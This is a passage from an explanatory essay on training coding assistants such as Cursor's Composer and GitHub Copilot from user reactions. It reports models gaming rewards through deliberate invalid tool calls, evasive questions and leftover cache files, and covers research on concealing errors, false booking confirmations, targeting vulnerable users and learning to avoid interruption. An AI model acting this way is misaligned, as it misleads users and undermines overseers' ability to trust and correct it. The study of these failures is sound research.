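RLinf had too few live users for a proper test, so it used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score completions from 0 to 10. On 1,000 Python test examples, training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 also seems to have stood in for users during training. The experiment therefore shows that training can raise a judge's scores, but it doesn't test whether the ten-second rule captures what developers want.

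### What Composer learned to avoid

Composer receives a wider range of reactions than Tab because developers can undo its edits, build on them or reply with a complaint. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase. It also reduced follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction by 3.13% and latency by 10.3%.

The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. It also doesn't specify how long an edit had to persist or how it identified messages expressing dissatisfaction. Faster responses may account for some of the improvement, since delays alone changed users' behaviour in Chai's experiments. The persistence rate, like Tab's accept rate, can also rise if the model makes fewer risky edits.

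Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never received a negative reward.

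If the reward were +1 for success and −1 for failure, a proper attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would get an average reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. An attempt with a broken call would disappear from the data, so it would get no penalty. Penalties on proper attempts can make broken calls more likely, even though the discarded examples have no direct effect. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so when training makes proper attempts less likely, other outputs, including broken calls, become more likely.

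Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would now receive −1, so a proper attempt, at −0.6, would be the better choice.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, even when the request was clear enough to act on. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor reports that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply without intervention, because a "particular quirk" in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed.

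Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but a reward that only deducted points for bad edits would produce it. If an undone edit scored −1 and a lasting edit scored 0, even an edit with a 90% chance of lasting would have an expected reward of −0.1. A question would score 0, so asking would have a higher expected reward than editing unless the edit was certain to last.

Composer was earning more reward by avoiding edits that might fail, so Cursor could not have detected the problem from the reward alone. It noticed by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward to stabilise that rate. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

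Both cases are intervention avoidance, because Composer reduced its penalties by leaving risky work undone. Cursor doesn't report how common either behaviour became. It argues that real users make cheating easier to detect, but the invalid calls and missing edits in its two examples were also obvious in the data.

### When doing nothing is useful

Tab and Composer could both get a reward of 0 by leaving the code alone. For Tab, this is often right, because the developer hasn't asked for anything. A wrong suggestion interrupts them, while without a suggestion they have to type at most a few extra keystrokes. But developers do ask Composer for something, so an unnecessary question leaves their request unfulfilled and gives them more to do.

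A reward for Composer therefore has to include the cost of not doing the work. With Tab's numbers, an edit has an expected reward of $p - 0.25$, so the model avoids any edit with less than a 25% chance of success. If leaving a clear request undone cost 0.2, the model should make the edit whenever

$$p - 0.25 > -0.2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.05.$$

That penalty shouldn't apply to every question. If a developer asks Composer to "remove the old settings" and the project contains two sets, asking which one they mean is much better than guessing. Cursor wants Composer to clarify ambiguous requests, so its reward has to distinguish useful questions from evasive ones. Meta's thumbs-up classifier was biased the other way, towards guessing.

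### Later versions of Composer

It is unclear whether Cursor still uses the live loop. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes several changes to training but doesn't mention the loop. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model must rewrite it. Automated tests provide the reward, so the task doesn't require a user.

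Composer 2.5 also learned from short written hints. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor wrote a reminder of the available tools and used it to correct the model's output for that turn only. The method resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation, but uses Cursor's hint instead of the user's next message.

Composer still hacked its reward when the reward didn't come from users. In one synthetic task, it found a leftover cache file and used it to recover the signature of the function it was supposed to rewrite. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface.

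Composer's future is also uncertain because SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) had reported in July that Cursor helped to train Grok 4.5. On 30 November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had become Grok Build and kept its agent harness, the software that connects the model to the developer's files and tools. That doesn't establish whether developers' reactions still train the model.

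### GitHub trains against a judge

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company also optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later also reported accepted and retained characters, a measure that excludes code developers accept and then revert.

GitHub Copilot's current model for inline suggestions can complete code at the cursor, change nearby lines and edit distant parts of a project. VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) describes it as available to paid Copilot users. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) explain how they trained it in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. A large language model judged the quality of each suggestion, and a set of rules rejected faults such as code that no longer compiled. The reward was 1 if the suggestion passed and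 0 if it failed. They did not use accepted and dismissed suggestions directly as rewards.

Developers' reactions still influenced this reward. Gong and colleagues had the judge assess recorded cases, compared its verdicts with signals such as acceptance and dismissal, and used an AI agent to revise the judge's instructions where the two differed. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer good suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer bad ones. They measured these gains on the same cases they had used to revise the instructions, so the judge may do less well on new ones.

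They also tried to select training examples with simple rules based on recorded outcomes, but the rules kept some poor edits and threw out useful ones, so they used an AI judge for this too. Some examples used developers' own work more directly. These came from recorded editing sessions and used the developer's next action as the reference answer.

In this system, the score for suggesting nothing depends on the reference answer. If the reference contains no edit, the model earns 1 for making no suggestion and 0 for making one. If the reference contains an edit and the model suggests nothing, a separate version of the judge decides whether that was reasonable. Suggesting nothing needs a score of only 0.5 to pass, while an edit needs 0.8, because leniency in ambiguous cases had produced models that did better with users. But the model can still lose reward by suggesting nothing when a developer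 clearly needed an edit, which can't happen under Tab's simplified reward.

A judge also makes it easier to keep the data on-policy. In the first phase of training, the current model wrote eight responses to each recorded situation, and the judge scored them immediately. Those eight scores also provided the baseline for that situation. GitHub didn't have to deploy a new checkpoint every few hours to get new rewards, but it had to rely on the judge's estimate of what developers wanted.

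This reward was open to hacking too. To encourage the model to suggest several related edits at once, the researchers added up to 0.2 to the score of responses with more than one edit if the judge rated them highly enough. Models trained with the bonus made slightly more edits, but some were trivial comments that only increased the count. In an offline test, the median acceptance rate was 30.7% for models trained with the bonus and 34.4% for those trained without it. The researchers removed the bonus, although they caution that the two groups of models also differed in other ways.

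### What changed for Copilot's users

GitHub compared the new model with the two models it was replacing, first on its own and then together with four changes to the editor. One change stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form. The last column shows the effect of this change alone, with the new model in both groups. All figures are relative changes with 95% margins of error. Retained characters are those still in the code 30 seconds after acceptance.

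| Measure per user | New model only | New model and four editor changes | No repeated suggestions, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% (± 7.5) | +4.4% (± 7.4) | −1.5% (± 5.9) |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% (± 12.2) | −10.1% (± 9.9) | −22.4% (± 8.9) |
| Accepted and retained characters | −13.3% (± 7.5) | −3.3% (± 5.7) | +1.4% (± 5.8) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% (± 1.6) | −11.0% (± 1.1) | +4.3% (± 1.2) |

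On its own, the new model was faster, but developers dismissed more of its suggestions and kept fewer characters. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed, so a reward based on acceptance alone could have missed these changes. Developers may have kept fewer characters because they deleted more code or because the suggestions they accepted were shorter. Gong and colleagues suspected that developers sometimes accepted a promising but incomplete suggestion and later rewrote it. The team had already added training examples and a second judge to encourage more complete code.

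An editor change that prevented repeated suggestions reduced dismissals by more than a fifth without any change to the model. Accepted suggestions fell by 10.2% when GitHub turned off another feature, which shows the start of a suggestion before the model has finished it. A company that used these reactions as rewards could therefore penalise or credit a model for the quality of the interface.

Developers also explicitly dismiss only a small share of the suggestions they see. With the new model and all four editor changes, they dismissed 1.7% of suggestions shown as grey text within the code and 5.3% of the others. They presumably ignored most of the suggestions they didn't want. RLinf's ten-second rule would label all of these ignored suggestions as rejections, while GitHub counts them separately.

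The evidence that users were better off is weak. The second part of VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports significant "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". After a correction for the 12 measures in the experiment, the gain in speed is still statistically significant, but the 10.1% fall in dismissals is not. Gong and colleagues also surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal test. Of the 25 who replied, three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference.

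GitHub had also tested 24 candidate models on users during the project, so user behaviour influenced which model it released, even though individual reactions didn't set the rewards. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a release by its test results can exaggerate its benefits.

*Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some users wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted Copilot to do more. GitHub therefore trained the model to offer low, medium and high eagerness settings. The researchers collected responses from several versions of the model, removed the poor responses and sorted the rest by edit distance. Smaller changes became examples for the low setting, and larger ones for the high setting.

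Cursor's 25% threshold is a similar choice about how much help to offer. A developer working through delicate code might prefer 50%, while one filling in a familiar pattern might be happy with 10%, and a single threshold can't suit both.

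## Why fewer interventions can mean better work or hidden errors

Cursor's live training reduced the number of messages from dissatisfied users, but the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from better code. A user has to notice a problem and decide to act before intervening on a bad answer, and training can affect both steps.

### What lowers the rate

Let $q$ be the probability that an answer has a defect, $d$ the probability that the user notices the defect, and $a$ the probability that a user who has noticed it then acts. Users sometimes intervene on sound answers too, with probability $f$. The probability of an intervention is

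$$P(\text{intervention}) = q\,d\,a + (1-q)\,f.$$

If a company scores an intervention as −1 and its absence as 0, the average reward is this probability with a minus sign, and training favours any change that lowers it. The derivatives give the effect of a small change in each quantity:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial q} = d\,a - f, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial d} = q\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial a} = q\,d.$$

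As long as some answers have defects that users can notice and act on, the reward rises when users notice fewer of those defects or act on them less often. It also rises when the model makes fewer errors, provided that users intervene more often on defective answers than on sound ones ($d\,a > f$).

The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. At the start, 30% of answers have a defect, and users notice 80% of defects and act on 75% of those they notice. They also intervene on 5% of sound answers.

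| Change | Intervention rate | Unnoticed defects | All uncorrected defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Half as many defects ($q = 0.15$) | 0.1325 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Users notice half as often ($d = 0.4$) | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Users act half as often ($a = 0.375$) | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Halving the share of defects that users notice earns slightly more reward than halving the defects themselves, although it triples the share of answers with an unnoticed defect. Halving the defects earns less because it replaces defective answers with sound ones, and users still intervene on some sound answers.

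But halving each quantity is an arbitrary comparison. Reducing defects by ten percentage points, from 30% to 20%, lowers the intervention rate by 5.5 points, while reducing detection by the same amount, from 80% to 70%, lowers it by only 2.25. The outcome of training therefore depends on which changes the model is able to make. Doing a task properly may be the easiest way to earn more reward if the model can almost do it already, but when the task is too hard, rewording a wrong answer to hide the error is easier than correcting it.

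The penalty also discourages candour. Suppose the model starts telling users to check the notice period against their lease, which raises the share of defects they notice from 80% to 95%. The rate of unnoticed defects falls from 0.06 to 0.015, but the intervention rate rises from 0.215 to about 0.249, so the more honest model receives a lower reward.

In an extreme case, the penalty is larger for sound answers than for defective ones. With these values of $a$ and $f$, this would happen if users noticed fewer than one defect in 15, because sound answers would then lead to more interventions. In Huang's data on pushback, users similarly objected more often when the assistant correctly disputed a belief than when it endorsed a false one.

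### Concealment, persuasion and avoidance

Concealment, such as citing clause 12 to support the wrong notice period, lowers $d$. The policy gradient can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, and coding agents do sometimes exaggerate their success. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce found such exaggeration in 1.8% of the sessions in their dataset.

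The model can lower $a$ by persuading the user not to object. If the tenant notices the 30 days and asks about it, the model might reply that landlords rarely insist on more. A lower $a$ can also be harmless, since people reasonably ignore errors like a misplaced comma. A log of interventions doesn't show whether a user sensibly ignored a minor error or the model talked them out of a valid objection.

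A model can also avoid the task, which leaves the user with nothing to correct. Suppose 70% of attempts at a hard request contain a defect, with the other values as before. An attempt then leads to an intervention with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.435$. If fewer than 43.5% of users would object to getting general advice about notice periods instead of a letter, the model earns more reward by giving the advice. For an easy request with a 10% defect rate, the threshold is only 10.5%. Avoidance should therefore be most common on hard tasks, as it was when Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

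### What each training target rewards

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a robot while a supervisor watches and takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong. The method penalizes these interventions by giving a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step. The paper compares it with DAgger, a family of methods that train the robot to copy what the supervisor did.

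Training with the penalty worked two to three times better on average than the best version of DAgger, and the gap widened as the supervisors became less skilled. Luo and colleagues argue that it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, while a car trained to avoid takeovers can learn not to get so close. But their method requires the timing of interventions to reflect how well the robot is doing.

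*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied what happens when that timing conveys less information. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, which met the objective perfectly but meant it never landed.

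They explain the failure by asking how many policies avoid every intervention. If the supervisor objects to any departure from the best action, only the best policy does. If the supervisor objects to just one dangerous action, many policies avoid intervention, including useless ones, and the penalty gives no reason to choose a good one. Their remedy is to keep the new policy $\pi$ close to an earlier policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task. It maximises

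$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right].$$

Here $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of an intervention when the robot takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the earlier one, and $\omega$ sets the size of the penalty for departing. When $\omega$ is small, the method mostly chooses among policies that avoid interventions, favoring those whose actions were likely under the earlier policy. With this penalty added, the lander learned to land.

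RLHF uses the same kind of term to keep a language model near its reference model. The term should discourage strange forms of avoidance, such as refusing every request for a letter, because the reference model seldom does that. It probably protects much less against concealment, because a reference model often writes text like a confident sentence with the wrong notice period. The remedy also depends on what the earlier policy has learned. When Pronovost and colleagues used an earlier policy trained on the intervention signal alone, its success rate of nearly 50% hardly changed. They simulated all the supervisors, so the method still needs a test with people.

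Supervised fine-tuning on the user's corrected text doesn't reward the model for hiding errors in the same way, although the model can still copy errors that the user overlooked.

The incentive returns if the company also trains the model on the answers users leave alone, as examples of good work. In the illustration above, users leave 78.5% of answers alone, and about 15% of those have a defect. If users notice defects half as often, that share rises to 24%. A reward model trained on preference pairs can create a similar problem, because it gives high scores to answers that users are likely to accept. Policy-gradient training on those scores can then raise acceptance without improving quality.

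A model trained only with penalties may not learn the skill it lacked. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyzes interventions in policy-gradient training and shows that a step contributes nothing to the update when the supervisor's action replaces the policy's own. The policy can therefore stay unreliable in the situations where it most often needs help. A coding agent would have the same problem if a developer took over to write a difficult function and the company trained only on the agent's own output. A common remedy is to combine the penalty with an imitation loss on the steps that the supervisor took over.

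### Rewarding one answer or a whole conversation

A company also has to decide how far ahead to look when it assigns a reward. It might score each answer by the user's immediate reaction, or add up every intervention in the conversation and apply the total to all the answers in it.

A longer view can make concealment less profitable because some hidden errors come to light later. Take an answer with a defect, and let $p = d\,a$ be the chance that the user corrects it at once. If the user doesn't, let $s$ be the chance that the user discovers and corrects the error before the company calculates the reward. An immediate correction costs 1 and a late one costs $c$. The expected penalty is

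$$p + (1-p)\,s\,c,$$

and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1 - s\,c$. Hiding the defect lowers $p$, so it increases the reward whenever $s\,c$ is less than 1. If the company looks only at the immediate reaction, $s$ is 0 and hiding always pays. If half of the surviving errors come to light during the conversation, a late correction has to cost more than twice as much as an early one before hiding becomes a losing strategy. Counting all interventions equally isn't enough, because some hidden errors will escape.

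Rewarding the whole conversation, rather than each answer's immediate reception, also makes new tactics possible. An assistant could use its early answers to convince the tenant that it has checked everything against the lease, so that the tenant reads later letters less carefully. Only the whole-conversation reward credits the early reassurance for this later effect.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person's way of judging outcomes stays the same. In the paper's model, the reward is $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where $\theta_t$ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. A system that maximises the sum of these rewards may therefore have an incentive to change the person.

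In one of their examples, a recommender system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one gives +100. The first two rewards cancel out, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Under Bob's original preferences, converting him would never be the best choice, however far ahead the system planned.

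Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases in which influence permanently changes a person's preferences. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than under the best policy without it, influence is optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead.

Planning only one step ahead can also lead a system to mislead users. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust in later recommendations, so only a short-sighted system chooses it. They conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

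Rewarding an assistant for single answers encourages errors that users won't spot immediately. Rewarding it for whole conversations can penalise some of those errors, but can also encourage it to make users less critical or steer them towards easier work.

### Interruptions a model should not learn from

Some interventions aren't meant to teach the model anything. An operator may have to stop a machine for safety, and it would be dangerous if the machine learned to prevent this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job, and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward for those trips. This lowers the average reward for going outside to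 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside even though the operator never penalized it for going out.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the limit, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, so an interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually came next, including one the operator forced on the agent, so the agent learns to avoid interruptions. They showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this, but left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradient methods, can easily be made safely interruptible.

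Their theory assumes that the reward is correct and separate from the interruptions. When a company derives the reward from interventions, an algorithm that ignored all interventions would have nothing to learn from. The company could still try to exclude some, such as emergency stops or stops caused by a ringing phone.

Deleting the interrupted sessions can make things worse. Suppose a coding agent has two ways to restructure a database. A cautious method works in 70 of 100 sessions, and users let all 100 run to the end. A hasty method works in 50 of 100, and users stop the other 50 before the agent does damage. Deleting the stopped sessions makes the hasty method appear to succeed every time and the cautious one only 70% of the time.

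*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the same point with a small decision problem. Ignoring a discount for delay, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. Deleting the interrupted episodes raises the estimate for the worse action to 2/3, so the agent switches to it and gets interrupted more often. For a similar reason, Composer made invalid tool calls more often after Cursor discarded the examples that contained them.

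*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) shows that removing some observations can keep agents safely interruptible when they learn independently in a shared environment, provided they can detect interruptions. A stop is easy to detect in a chat log, but the reason for it is often missing.

### Habits that look like goals

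A model that hides errors may use confident wording out of habit, because answers with that wording earned more reward in training. It may instead have learned a goal of avoiding interventions, in which case it would predict what might cause one and choose its words to prevent it. Both can produce identical text, for example in a letter to a landlord.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that simple mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks strategic. In its experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could exploit a flaw in either to earn one extra point. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost three points.

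Langlois and Everitt compared several algorithms, each over 100 runs. Evolution strategies, which search for whichever policy earns the most reward, always learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept catching it. They consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

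The successful policy only had to specify an action for each of three states. It needed no belief about the supervisor or wish to avoid being caught, even though it looks like a plan to deceive the supervisor. The policy gradient also increases total reward, so it could plausibly produce similar behaviour, although Langlois and Everitt didn't test that method.

Changing the circumstances could help distinguish a habit from a goal. Suppose a company adds a panel that checks every number in a letter against the lease. Confident wording no longer prevents corrections, so a model with the goal of avoiding them might switch to another tactic, such as leaving the numbers out. A model with only a habit of confident wording would keep writing the same way until further training changed it.

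The evidence from language models is limited. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and some learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Given a private space for reasoning, the trained models showed some strategic planning, but more often they justified whatever training had rewarded. This fits a habit better than a goal, but the researchers caution that such training may make written reasoning a less faithful guide to what drives the model.

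### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but developers trying to finish their work are "less forgiving". They complain, and Cursor can use each attempted hack as a bug report to improve its training. If the reward truly measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

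Fewer interventions can mean better work because many errors are hard to hide. Code that doesn't compile fails within seconds, however confidently the agent describes it. Developers return to the same project the next day and find many of the remaining problems. A trick for hiding errors also has to work on many people with different knowledge. If each user has only a 1% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of 500 will notice is over 99%. Luo and colleagues' results show that avoiding interventions can produce very good work when supervisors intervene at the right moments.

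If one user in a hundred complains about a trick, an engineer may discover the problem, but the other 99 users still give the model a good reward. Training will continue to favour the trick until someone changes the reward. Cursor itself found Composer's evasive questions through monitoring.

Users can correct the model through the reward alone only if they see most failures before the company calculates the reward. The assumption that the reward captures what users want also depends on this, because users can't respond to defects they haven't found.

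The developers in Baumann and colleagues' study interrupted or pushed back about half the time, but they typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output.

Security vulnerabilities are a partial measure of how much that inspection misses. Baumann and colleagues used an automated scanner to look for new vulnerabilities in commits, comparing sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code with sessions in which the agent and the developer both contributed.

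| | Agent wrote nearly everything | Agent and developer both wrote code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code that reached a commit | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 |

A reward for surviving code would favour the sessions in the first column, even though their commits contained about three times as many vulnerabilities per line. Developers committed all of this code, so their checks either missed the vulnerabilities or let them through. The comparison is observational, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Baumann and colleagues point out that more code may have survived because it was better targeted, or because developers examined it less closely.

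Developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, but that doesn't prove they overlooked the vulnerabilities. Even the higher rate was only about one vulnerability per 2,100 lines, so objecting to every one would barely have changed the rate of pushback. A rare but serious defect barely affects an average intervention rate, whether or not users notice it.

Some functional errors are also hard to see. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes code that runs without errors but gives the wrong output because the agent misunderstood the business rules. A user can see immediately that a to-do list is in the wrong order, but an incorrect tax calculation may go unnoticed until an accountant checks the books.

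Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough to reveal a crash but often too short to reveal a security hole or a wrong tax rule. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

Waiting longer gives errors more time to appear, but makes it harder to identify the action that caused them. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed the interventions in their simulations, the method that only avoided interventions performed worse, while the version that stayed close to the earlier policy still performed well. In ordinary use, errors can also take much longer than a session to appear. The tenant may learn that the notice period was wrong only when the landlord replies weeks later, after the company has counted the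 letter as a success.

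## Experiments and incidents in which models hid errors or pleased users

In an experiment, unlike in a company's log, researchers can know which answers are wrong. They can therefore tell whether training changed the share of defective answers ($q$), the chance that a user notices a defect ($d$) or the chance that a user who notices a defect acts on it ($a$).

Williams and colleagues found the false booking confirmations in the 2024 study that most resembles a live training loop. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model, and updated it in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels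 with KTO, then collected new conversations with the updated model, which kept the data on-policy, as in Cursor's loop.

They built about 128,000 opening situations, in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
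| Help with bookings | A booking that seemed to go through | To hide the failure, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky act | Conversations in which the user tried it and enjoyed it | To nudge the user towards trying it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before KTO training, the model behaved well in nearly every case, except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued, even though the model's safety training could have kept them too rare for KTO to reinforce.

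### A booking that never happened

In one of the booking examples, a user wants three tickets for the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary present for their parents. The user gives the date and the theatre, and the assistant calls a search tool. The tool returns a database error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The user sees neither the call nor the error.

Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted that something had gone wrong, so training made such admissions rarer. Instead, the model might say that the booking had succeeded, question the plan (for example, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or ask for more details as if it had never called the tool.

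The tool failed every time, so the model could not make the booking and $q$ could not fall. A false confirmation lowers $d$ because the user has no sign that anything is wrong. The request for more details also lowers $d$ for a while. Talking the user out of the booking is closer to lowering $a$, because someone who no longer wants the tickets has no reason to complain about not getting them.

### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

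Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. These vulnerable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A model that harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else would misbehave in only 2% of conversations, which would barely change an average over all users. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

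In a follow-up, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model still learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the groups apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

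A model trained on interventions might learn a similar pattern. Some users check every figure in a letter and others send it unread, and an assistant that remembers past conversations has plenty of clues about who does which. Unsupported confidence would draw few corrections from the second group. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, but their results make it plausible that a model would learn the difference in training.

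### Safeguards that changed the deception

The researchers first tried to fix this by mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. Scores on the public benchmarks improved, however, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried versions of this filter that used a general instruction, a written list of principles or a five-point harm score. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

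In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter excluded conversations with false confirmations from the good examples. Conversations in which the assistant talked the user out of the trip still passed and earned good ratings. The filter had blocked one way of lowering $d$ but not the one through $a$. A family with a false confirmation finds out on arriving at the theatre, whereas a user who dropped the plan may never learn that the tool had failed.

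In the therapy and political settings, by contrast, the filter was good at recognising harmful conversations and removed much of the worst material. But it judged some borderline cases acceptable, and the model still learned from them to produce harmful replies consistently.

### What simulated ratings can establish

The obvious weakness of these experiments is their simulated users. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the assistant and the person rating it. In Huang's comparison of real and simulated users, one simulator responded to errors and disagreement quite differently from people, so these experiments are not good evidence of how often a live product would deceive its users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that never works, and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does.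 Testing on real users would have been expensive and, for conversations about drug use or violence, hard to justify.

Their ratings were also explicit, while stops, regenerations and edits are implicit, but both kinds of feedback can give a model an incentive to hide errors. Suppose 60% of users ask for another attempt after an honest report that the booking failed, and 5% do so after a false confirmation. If the company scores each regeneration as −1, the honest report scores −0.6 on average and the false confirmation −0.05. The size of the gap depends on these invented percentages, but it is hard to think of a product in which people retry more often after being told that everything worked.

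The result doesn't seem to depend on one model or algorithm. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the method, which used only supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations, led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself remove the risk. This fine-tuning approach is close to how Meta uses its classifiers that predict whether users will continue or give a thumbs-up.

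In theory, rewarding a model over a longer conversation should give it more scope to influence the user, but training over as many as ten turns produced no more harm than training over one or two. The researchers blame unstable training and expect better algorithms to find strategies for influencing users over many turns.

They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They raise the possibility that the training contributed, but this overlap alone doesn't show whether it did.

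### Wrong answers that convinced real people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge outputs from models before and after training with PPO. They asked whether training made the answers better or only more convincing.

In one task, reading comprehension, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The other task was to write short programs that solve difficult puzzles. The reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, which imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple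 tests of their own.

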